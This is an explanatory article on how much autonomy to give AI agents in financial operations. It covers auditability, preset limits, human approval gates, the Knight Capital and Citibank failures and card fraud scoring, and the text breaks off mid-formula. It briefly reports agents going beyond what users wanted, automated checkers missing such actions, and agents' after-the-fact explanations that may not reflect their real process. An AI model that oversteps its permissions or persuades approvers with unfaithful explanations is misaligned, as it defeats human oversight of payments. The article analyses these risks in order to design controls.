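# How much autonomy to give AI systems in regulated financial operations

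## What autonomy and auditability mean when a system handles money

Financial operations are the routine work of moving money and keeping account of it, such as paying suppliers, settling trades and holding enough cash in the right accounts. Banks and payment firms do this work under licence from a supervisor. Corporate treasuries, which manage companies' cash, do it subject to audit and mostly through banks' systems. Software has done much of this work for decades. Banks' systems pay standing orders automatically, and their fraud filters decline suspicious card purchases at the till.

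An AI agent can do a wider range of tasks than these older programs. It plans steps and acts through software tools, for example to prepare or send a payment, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from vast amounts of it. A firm that runs an agent must decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. This is difficult because a system that handles unforeseen cases well is often hard to limit in advance, and its actions are often hard to reconstruct afterwards. Fixed rules are easy to check but handle only the cases they were written for.

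### One supplier payment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a manufacturer orders machine parts for €48,000 and the supplier sends an invoice. A clerk enters the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank details, then matches the invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. A manager approves the expense. The treasury chooses a payment date and account, and a second employee releases the payment to the bank. The bank screens it for fraud and sanctions and sends it through a payment system to the supplier's bank. A day or so later, someone at the manufacturer matches the payment to the bank statement.

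An AI system could enter at almost any of these steps, with more or less freedom. It could assist by fetching the order and the delivery record and showing them with the invoice. It could recommend paying on the 28th to get a discount, or holding the invoice because the bank details have changed. It could act with approval, building the payment in the bank's portal and stopping at an approval gate, where it must wait for a person to approve. Or it could release the money on its own, in which case people might not notice the payment until someone reads the bank statement.

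### The four autonomy levels

These four steps make up the autonomy level, which is how far a system acts without a person. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) applies them to five kinds of financial work.

| Work | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management | Surface information | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance the portfolio |
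| Anti-money-laundering checks | Retrieve evidence | Recommend what to do with an alert | Close or escalate the alert | Monitor and act |
| Lending | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |
| Settlement between two firms' agents | Match records | Propose terms | Submit the settlement | Negotiate and settle |

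The same model could appear in any column. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the general point that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A simple agent that runs calculations all day in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that has to consult its user before every step. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), borrows the five names but uses "consultant" for an AI that advises a human, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang use it for a user whom the agent asks for direction. A scale is harder to misread if its levels are named after what the system may do.

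Moving a model one column to the right changes nothing inside it, yet it changes what the firm must be able to prove. Han's example is a credit agent. If it only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision and can answer for it. If it denies the loan, the institution must later explain and support a decision that no employee made. Han writes this as a gap:

G = max(0, R − V)

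R is the verification that the delegated authority requires, and V is the verification that the retained records allow. For the €48,000 invoice, R is small while the agent only fetches documents, because the clerk reads them too. R grows once the agent releases the payment, because an auditor six months later will want to know which invoice it acted on, which version of the model was running, who gave it the right to pay and why it accepted the account number. If the firm still keeps the same thin log, V has not changed, and a gap, G, opens between R and V.

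The gap is specific to one decision, one auditor and one standard of proof, so nobody can certify that a model is free of it. Han says a firm can close the gap by reducing the agent's authority, keeping a faithful record of each step, or preserving the exact model and data so that someone can rerun the decision. The reasoning is sound, but the measure is weak. Han expresses the gap in bits of information, and concedes that a firm could satisfy the formula by storing many bits unrelated to the decision. Han also predicts that the autonomy firms grant will level off where their evidence runs out, but leaves that prediction to later research.

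The firm needs this evidence because it remains responsible for work it delegates to an AI system. Four UK regulators, including the FCA, said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation deploying it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In November, the FCA said it expects firms to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls that requires, as described in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Mills adds that accountability gets harder to trace as autonomy grows, and doubts that full autonomy fits the current UK framework.

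### Controlling, auditing and explaining

People often use "transparent" or "governable" to cover three properties that a system can have separately. A system is controllable if people can set limits on what it can do before it acts and stop it while it acts. It is auditable if someone outside the system can establish afterwards what it did, on what inputs, under whose authority and why. Explainability is narrower and covers only the reasons. It requires an account of how the inputs actually led to the result, not just a plausible story told afterwards.

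A payment agent with a €5,000 cap, an off switch and a log that holds only dates and amounts is controllable but barely auditable. The firm can be sure that no single payment exceeded €5,000 without knowing why the agent paid a particular supplier twice. Han gives a case that separates explaining a decision from reconstructing it. A bank may have a faithful explanation for refusing a mortgage but lack the stored system states it would need to reconstruct the refusal. It may also be able to rerun a money-laundering check perfectly without learning why the system escalated the case.

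Practitioners seem to be emphasizing control. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said the traditional emphasis on how a model maps inputs to outputs was no longer tenable for more complex systems, and wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum that Bank and FCA officials chair, include a similar suggestion to use predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses. The firms expressing these views would like validation to get easier, which doesn't make them wrong. But guardrails only limit the damage an agent can do, and don't show an auditor why it paid a particular supplier.

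### The same unusual invoice, handled two ways

Now suppose the parts supplier has merged with a competitor. Its invoice has a new company name, a €3,900 deduction for a damaged delivery in March, and a new account for payment.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A typical payment rule of this kind pays if the supplier's name is in the ledger, the amount is within 2% of the purchase order and the account matches the one on file. This invoice fails all three tests, so the rule stops it every time and a clerk has to sort it out. A flawed rule repeats its mistakes just as consistently. If the check for duplicates compares invoice numbers character by character, it will miss a second copy of invoice 1047 labelled 1047-A. Anyone who can read the rule can find this flaw, but such copies will keep going through until a programmer fixes it.

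A probabilistic system bases its output on estimated likelihoods, and that output may vary between identical runs, as it does with many language models. An agent built on such a model could find the merger announcement in the mailbox, connect the two company names, locate the credit for the March delivery and work out that the lower amount is correct, saving the clerk an hour. It could also accept the new account because the letter announcing it looks genuine, and forging such letters is a standard method of invoice fraud. Nobody can list in advance every letter the agent will receive, so testing can measure its error rate on a sample but cannot guarantee that it will handle the next invoice correctly. The agent can give a fluent reason afterwards for what it did, but Han warns that this reason may not reflect the process that led to the payment.

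This tendency has exceptions. A few thousand payment rules written by different people over twenty years can interact in ways that none of them foresaw. A simple statistical score with fixed weights estimates a probability, but it returns the same number for the same inputs and can be documented on one page. Even when a model is stable, updating it can make past decisions impossible to reproduce. In Han's experiment with credit data, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold, so an auditor with only the new version could not reproduce the old refusal. A firm can also combine the two kinds of system. The agent interprets the invoice, and separate deterministic software enforces a hard limit, which is a cap or prohibition that applies whatever the agent decides. For example, a ban on paying any account that a person has not verified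 would keep the forged letter from working, without anyone needing to understand the model.

### Whether the money can come back

The cost of a wrong payment depends partly on its reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo it, how fast and at what cost. Reversibility differs greatly between payment methods.

If the manufacturer pays a small invoice by company card and the supplier charges it twice, the card issuer can dispute the second charge. Under the card networks' rules, the supplier's bank has to return the money unless the supplier can justify the charge. The time limit for many disputes is about four months. A bank transfer is harder to reverse. The manufacturer can usually cancel it before its payment date, but after the transfer is executed, the bank can only ask for the money back, which generally works only if the recipient agrees and still has it. With instant transfers,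 the time to cancel shrinks to seconds.

Large payments between banks run through real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, such as CHAPS in Britain and Fedwire in the United States. Banks settle these payments one by one in central bank money, the balances they hold at the central bank. Each payment reaches settlement finality, the legal point after which nobody can revoke it, almost at once. Legislators have protected finality so that the receiving bank can use the money immediately without worrying that the sending bank might fail later that day. A mistaken payment then comes back only if the recipient sends a new payment, voluntarily or because a court orders it.

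So "act alone" is the same autonomy level for a card with a low limit as for an RTGS payment, but the consequences are very different. Once a payment is final, an off switch can only stop later ones, so every control that matters has to come before release. Small reversible payments can also cause harm. An agent that makes the same €40 mistake ten thousand times leaves the firm with ten thousand disputes to file, each with its own deadline.

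### Who prepares and who releases

Firms had a check on payments before release long before they had AI. Under separation of duties, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. Many firms also assign changes to suppliers' bank details to a third person. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a second person can catch an honest mistake.

An agent that prepares payments for a human to release fits this arrangement, as long as its login doesn't have permission to release them. An agent that acts alone does both jobs, so the firm needs something else to check its work. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice, because whatever led the first copy to accept the forged letter would probably mislead the second too. Independent deterministic checks are better, though they still catch only the problems their designers anticipated.

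Keeping a human in the second position works only if that person can check something. In TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, a manager at UiPath argues that a reviewer who sees a credible recommendation, but not which systems the agent consulted or what it has already done, easily becomes a rubber stamp. UiPath sells automation software of the kind the article recommends, but the point holds regardless. An employee who releases the €48,000 after reading only the agent's own summary hasn't verified the supplier's account, which they could do by phoning the supplier on a known number.

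### How much autonomy financial firms grant

The best official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The survey's categories are a close but not exact match for the four levels.

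| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Nearest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | Assist or recommend |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Act alone, inside narrow limits |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Act with approval |
| Initiate and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Act alone, broadly |

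The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several types of agent. The 2% that made the headlines is about two firms. The 46% deserves more attention, because an agent that carries out actions within predefined rules may well do so without anyone approving each one. How much freedom the agent has depends on how tight the rules are, which the percentage doesn't measure.

Participation in the survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted when it opened, and Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. Counting firms also gives a small insurer the same weight as a large bank, although the ten largest respondents ran 43% of all reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 2026 figure of 2% for full autonomy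 is a share of firms, whereas the 2% in the 2024 survey was a share of AI uses, as Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported, so the match is not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same.

Other surveys report much more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. If the report counts any action without a person's approval as "autonomy", its figure should be compared with the 46% instead, which removes most of the discrepancy. FT Longitude, together with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the banks had no defined "kill switch"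 for models that cross preset boundaries. SAS sells governance software and benefits from alarming results, and the survey covered credit and risk decisions more than payments. Still, the UK regulators found a milder form of the same weakness. Although 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

In the UK survey, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the coming year.

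## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citibank in 2020: failures of limits and of human approval

Firms that let agents act on their own systems rely on two safeguards, preset limits and human approval. Both are much older than AI agents and have failed expensively. In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because none of its limits could stop its own software. In 2020 three people at Citibank approved a transaction that mistakenly sent out almost $900 million. Neither case involved AI, so the novelty of AI models can't explain the failures.

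### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges and other venues. The fullest account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

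SMARS still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders without end if anyone started it.

Seven years later Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code over several days but missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The flag therefore started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

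In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades, in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. These positions eventually cost it more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

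Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the markets.

### A good record and a limit connected to nothing

Knight's failure was very easy to audit. Investigators could establish which server the technician had missed, what programmers had changed in 2003 and 2005, and which orders had set off the flood. The software was deterministic, so they didn't have to wonder whether it would have behaved differently on another day. Fourteen months later, the SEC named specific steps that might have prevented the failure, such as double-checking the new code's installation. Han's gap was therefore small for the events themselves. Knight's written description of its controls was much worse, and the SEC counted that as a separate violation.

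Part of the record existed before the damage. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of employees. Each referred to SMARS and to the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's position limit also failed. The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the sending of orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also collected positions from other sources, they couldn't tell quickly where these ones came from. Staff deciding whether to shut down a system need to know that within minutes, so logs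 that may let an investigator work it out later are not enough.

A rough calculation shows how much a connected limit could have reduced Knight's loss. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and short sales together. If they built up evenly, they grew by about $148 million a minute and would have reached the $2 million limit in about one second. A limit that tight on an account with mixed contents might often have interrupted legitimate trading. But even a $500 million cap would have stopped SMARS after about three and a half minutes, with a loss of about $35 million if losses rose in proportion to the positions. Knight knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

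The year before, Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls, mostly by listing them and confirming that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another desk had mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight responded with fixes for that particular mistake. Controls aimed at known causes can miss new ones, but a cap on total exposure works regardless of the cause, which makes hard limits attractive for AI agents.

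### What trading rules now require

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. It requires a broker to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker must also block erroneous orders, meaning those that are outside sensible bounds on price or size or that look like duplicates. It must document its controls, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC did not consider the same as certifying that its controls complied.

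Rule 15c3-5 doesn't explicitly require an off switch, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it malfunctioned. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, called the SEC's order specific to its facts but advised other brokers to consider carefully whether their own controls were reasonable and robust. The rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

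The European Union's standard, known as RTS 6, is more specific. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Several of its requirements read like a list of what Knight lacked:

- Before an order goes out, software must check it against limits on price, value and volume, and against a maximum number of messages.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it on again.
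- The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and it must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.
- The firm must test algorithms away from live markets, then introduce them under preset limits on the number of instruments, the size of orders and the positions they may take.
- Real-time monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds.

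A kill function, like an off switch for payments, can't undo what has already gone through. At Knight's average pace, the firm would have added about $300 million in positions while a supervisor took two minutes to decide. That's why both rules emphasize checks before an order leaves the firm.

Neither text was written with AI in mind, but regulators haven't treated that as an exemption. On 26 February 2026 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors on pre-trade controls, testing and governance. ESMA (2026) said the briefing also touches on AI because trading firms now use the technology so widely. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that RTS 6 never mentions AI, yet ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

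Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with exceptions for systems that only route orders and for post-trade processing (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA says this holds even where humans intervene. A firm therefore can't avoid the required controls by having an employee click "approve" on each order. Both sets of rules cover only trading, so they don't require such controls for a company whose agent pays suppliers, though it can adopt them voluntarily.

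### Three approvals for $894 million

Citibank's payment process involved three employees, one of whom had to approve the transfer. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, repaying the entire outstanding principal three years before the loan was due. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes the evening almost minute by minute.

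A few lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. The easiest way to record this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it, and to direct the principal to an internal "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank by default. To keep the principal in, an employee had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Citibank's manual explained this correctly, but the employee who set up the transaction filled in only PRINCIPAL.

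Citibank called its approval procedure "six-eye" because three people had to look at each transaction. The first entered it, the second checked it, and the third, a senior manager, gave final approval. All three believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The manager wrote back that it looked good and that the principal was going to wash. When the second employee released the transaction, a warning appeared that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. He expected $7.8 million of interest to leave, so he clicked "yes". Within an hour, the first employee filed screenshots that listed $894 million under "Amount Paid", which he took to mean that Flexcube had paid it into the wash account.

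At about nine the next morning, the second employee, who had checked and released the transaction the evening before, began reconciling the previous day's transactions. This is a routine comparison of the payments a bank expected with those that occurred. By 9:37 he had found the discrepancies and emailed the manager. The reconciliation showed him money that had moved, whereas the Flexcube screen had shown him instructions that he misunderstood.

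Even then, the three of them still believed they had read the screen correctly. The manager told his team that Flexcube wasn't working properly, and it took several more hours to establish that the software had correctly carried out the instructions entered.

Because the payments were final once settled, Citibank could not reverse them and had to ask the lenders to return the money. It began asking that afternoon, and about two hundred lenders returned some $385 million, or 43% of the principal. Ten investment managers, acting for another 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had good reason to keep the money, because investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

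In February 2021 a trial judge ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a genuine debt, provided the creditor had no notice of the mistake, and these payments had matched the debts exactly. The appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022, holding that the lenders did have notice and weren't yet entitled to repayment. Citibank had won its appeal 25 months after the mistake, but it still had to wait for the case to go back to the lower court.

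Citibank sent each lender a statement of the interest due shortly before it sent the payments. According to the trial judge's findings in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, published by Justia, one lender's statement was for $29,544.59, but its payment was $3,411,436.99. A simple deterministic check that compared the two figures before release would have stopped the payment.

### The $81 trillion credit

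Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, had a near miss in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), published in Fortune, is based on the Financial Times's account, which rests on internal documents and two people familiar with the matter. Two employees missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught it 90 minutes after the bank had posted it (Fortune, 2025). Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

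The cause is less well sourced. According to The Daily Hodl's *Third-Largest US Bank Adds $81,000,000,000,000 To Customer's Account Balance* (2025), also relaying the Financial Times, an employee was working in a rarely used manual system whose amount field came pre-filled with fifteen zeros, and didn't delete them. If so, the error closely resembles the Revlon payment, because in both cases an employee had to override a dangerous software default, the people assigned to review the entry missed the error, and someone found it by looking at balances.

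The two cases ended differently because the $81 trillion moved only between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, so the bank could reverse the transfer without anyone else's consent. Citigroup told Fortune that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving the bank. That is plausible for a sum larger than the value of the whole US stock market, but it is the bank's own claim. The same internal reporting recorded ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from thirteen the year before.

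### How much three reviewers are worth

The argument for having three people approve a payment is that an error gets through only if all three miss it. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of errors. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

Independence does nearly all of the work in that calculation. Suppose instead that for some share of payments, c, all three rely on the same screen and so reach the same verdict, while for the rest they judge independently. With p as the chance that one reviewer misses an error, the chance that all three miss it is

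P = c·p + (1 − c)·p³

| Share of payments judged from the same screen | Errors that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 10% | about 1 in 200 |
| 50% | about 1 in 40 |
| All | 1 in 20 |

The procedure is about forty times as likely to miss an error if the three reviewers share a screen for one payment in ten. If they share a screen for every payment, the second and third reviewers add no protection.

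Even 1 in 20 is too low for Citibank, because it assumes that someone reading the screen would usually notice the error. Nobody who shared the three employees' belief about the PRINCIPAL field could have noticed it there. The miss rate for that error was close to 100%, and adding more reviewers with the same belief would not have lowered it. An AI agent can easily recreate this situation. If it summarizes an invoice and three managers approve the summary, all three will miss whatever it left out.

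### How often people approve what an agent asks

The 5% is also only an assumption. Since the 1990s, psychologists have used the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for themselves. They first studied it largely in aviation, where a person with an automated aid may miss a problem that the aid doesn't flag, or follow the aid's advice even when the instruments contradict it. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve a long run of harmless requests gradually stop reading them.

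AI agents have made human approval easier to measure, because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reports the largest figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about its agent for writing software. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or take a similar action, up from 93% in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

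Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Three independent reviewers, each as inattentive as the average tester, would let through 64% of dangerous requests, far more than 1 in 8,000.

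This result may be weaker evidence for finance because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A treasury employee who releases a six-figure payment under her own name may well look harder. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing most of these requests with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the artificial setting doesn't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because both rates came from the same sort of people in that same setting.

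Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to run commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. People soon turn off approval requests that interrupt them too often, unless an administrator has locked the setting.

The automatic checker isn't an obvious substitute for a person who approves payments. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested a version of it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the checker let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Payment approval exists largely to confirm that someone with authority agreed to that particular payment. Anthropic says the checker is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems,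 and it repeated similar advice when it made the checker the default.

### When an approval gate still works

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures came from badly designed approval steps. Citibank's reviewers saw the wrong information and Anthropic's testers saw too many requests, and a firm can fix both problems. This reply is largely right, although the evidence is stronger for some fixes than for others.

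The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that making approval requests rarer helps. But rarity alone isn't enough, because they missed more than four in five even at the start. Citibank's approvers also missed the error in the Revlon transaction, which wasn't one of a long run of identical requests. To make approvals rare without losing control, a firm has to let deterministic rules handle ordinary payments. The manufacturer's €48,000 invoice could be paid without human approval if the amount, order and account all match, and go to a person only if the supplier's bank details have changed.

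Better information probably matters more. The Citibank employee who missed $894 million in the evening found it the next morning when he looked at a different list. Anthropic's users also behaved differently when Claude asked them to approve a whole plan rather than a single command, and they rejected 39% of plans. Some of those rejections surely reflected taste rather than danger, but they do show that people were reading before they clicked. For the changed bank details, a useful approval gate would show the old account beside the new one, with a field for who phoned the supplier and on which number. The agent's own explanation should come last, if at all, because it could persuade the approver to make a bad decision. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic checker for the same reason, and the checker performed worse in tests when it could read them along with the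 results of the agent's earlier actions.

A firm can also test its human approval step by planting errors, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers catch. Until it does, the 5% in the reviewer arithmetic is a guess, and a manager who grants an agent more autonomy because "a human approves everything" is relying on that guess.

Even a tested approval step needs a hard limit behind it. Revlon had sent Citibank $7.8 million for the lenders, and the bank paid them about $902 million. A rule against paying out more than Revlon had sent would have stopped the transfer, regardless of what the three reviewers believed about the PRINCIPAL field.

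## Card fraud screening: a probabilistic system that already acts alone

When a customer taps a card in a shop, software estimates the probability of fraud and approves or declines the payment based on that estimate. Nobody looks at the payment first, whereas Citibank had three people look at one transaction. Banks have let software make these decisions for decades, so card screening offers a long record of what happens when a probabilistic system acts on payments without human approval.

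### From the tap to the answer

The shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, which passes it through a card network such as Visa to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The network adds a risk score before the issuer approves or declines the request. In *Security at network scale*, Visa's chief risk officer, Fabara (2026), claims that Visa's software checks each transaction against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds. Axios' *Minute by minute*, an article that Visa sponsored, puts the scoring time at 20 milliseconds.

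A model can work with far fewer inputs. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses 14 in an example built on artificial data. They include the pace of recent purchases, the age of the account, how much of the credit limit the customer has used, whether the security code matched and whether the card was physically present. The model also uses past fraud at that merchant and at merchants of the same type, so it has some information even when the merchant is new.

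The model turns these inputs into a score, and the software compares the score with a threshold. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework for Real-Time Online Banking Transaction Fraud* (2026) describes a system whose developers choose the threshold during testing and keep it constant once the model goes live. Each payment then needs only one quick comparison before it goes through. If the score is too high, the software can stop the payment or ask for an extra check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. It logs the prediction and the outcome either way.

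Fixed rules and other models supplement the score. Fabara lists network-wide risk rules and transaction thresholds, and issuers run their own fraud models on top of Visa's score. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) explains that merchants using Stripe, an online payment processor, can also add rules that block or challenge payments above a risk level they choose. After a wave of card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to see which still work, Stripe also introduced dozens of hard limits on the number of requests its systems would process.

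Customers and issuers correct the system's mistakes after it has acted. A customer whose genuine payment fails can confirm her identity and try again, or use another card. If she finds a payment on her statement that she didn't make, she reports it to the issuer, which normally refunds her and may recover the money from the merchant's bank through a dispute. Visa then uses confirmed frauds to retrain its models, according to Fabara.

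### How much fraud gets through

*PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026), a paper mostly by Visa researchers, reports that customers made 329 billion payments and cash withdrawals with Visa-branded cards in the company's 2025 financial year. That is more than 10,000 a second. Spending one minute on each would take about three million full-time employees.

According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion card payments in Europe in 2024 were fraudulent, or about one in 6,500. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, compared with €2,155 for a fraudulent bank transfer.

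In Britain, criminals stole £594.9 million through card fraud in 2025, or 5.7p for every £100 spent, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, which represents the banks. Banks stopped another £1.33 billion, about 69% of what criminals tried to steal. The £1.33 billion combines fraud caught by scoring with fraud caught by other measures.

Neither set of figures covers genuine payments that banks declined by mistake. An issuer can't easily count these, because once it declines a payment, it can't observe whether that payment would have turned out to be fraudulent. The issuer also loses business. Visa (2019) cited a study by the research firm Javelin in which 51% of cardholders affected by a mistaken decline completed the purchase with another card.

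### Larger models, and where Visa keeps its AI agents

Payment companies have recently begun training much larger models on transactions. In May 2025 Stripe announced one trained on tens of billions of payments, and said it had raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%, from 59% to 97% according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. Two papers by Visa researchers also report improvements over production systems. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) claims a 111% improvement in detecting abnormal behaviour, and *TransactionGPT* (2025) claims a significant improvement. All these results come from the companies themselves. A detection rate is also hard to judge without knowing how many good payments the model blocked, since a model that declined every payment would catch all fraud.

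PersonaAgent, a system by Fang and colleagues, is more informative because Visa used it on live traffic. Visa's main fraud models take at least several months to update, since each new version needs integration and validation, but customers' and merchants' behaviour changes much faster. PersonaAgent therefore keeps summaries of recent behaviour outside the main model and refreshes them weekly. When a payment arrives, a small additional model looks up five summaries, for the card, the merchant's group, the type of business, the location, and the combination of business type and location. It then adjusts the main model's score.

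This improved Visa's business metric by 8.9% to 14.2% across four fraud models. The researchers scored the payments before knowing which were fraudulent, so the result is less likely to be inflated. But Visa keeps the metric's definition and absolute values confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much fraud the improvement represents.

PersonaAgent uses AI agents built on a language model to choose which behaviour to summarise and how to group businesses and locations. Visa then freezes those choices, and no language model takes part in the weekly refresh or in scoring. Fang and colleagues kept the language model offline to meet Visa's requirements for efficiency and determinism. Scoring takes one to two milliseconds for a batch of 1,000 payments. It is deterministic, so Visa can rerun a past decision exactly if it keeps the versions and inputs.

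### When declining a payment is worth it

An issuer has to weigh two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the issuer approves a fraud, and C the cost of refusing a good customer, including lost fees and the risk that she switches to another card. Approving costs p × L on average. Declining costs (1 − p) × C on average, because refusing a fraudster costs nothing. The issuer should therefore decline when

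p × L > (1 − p) × C

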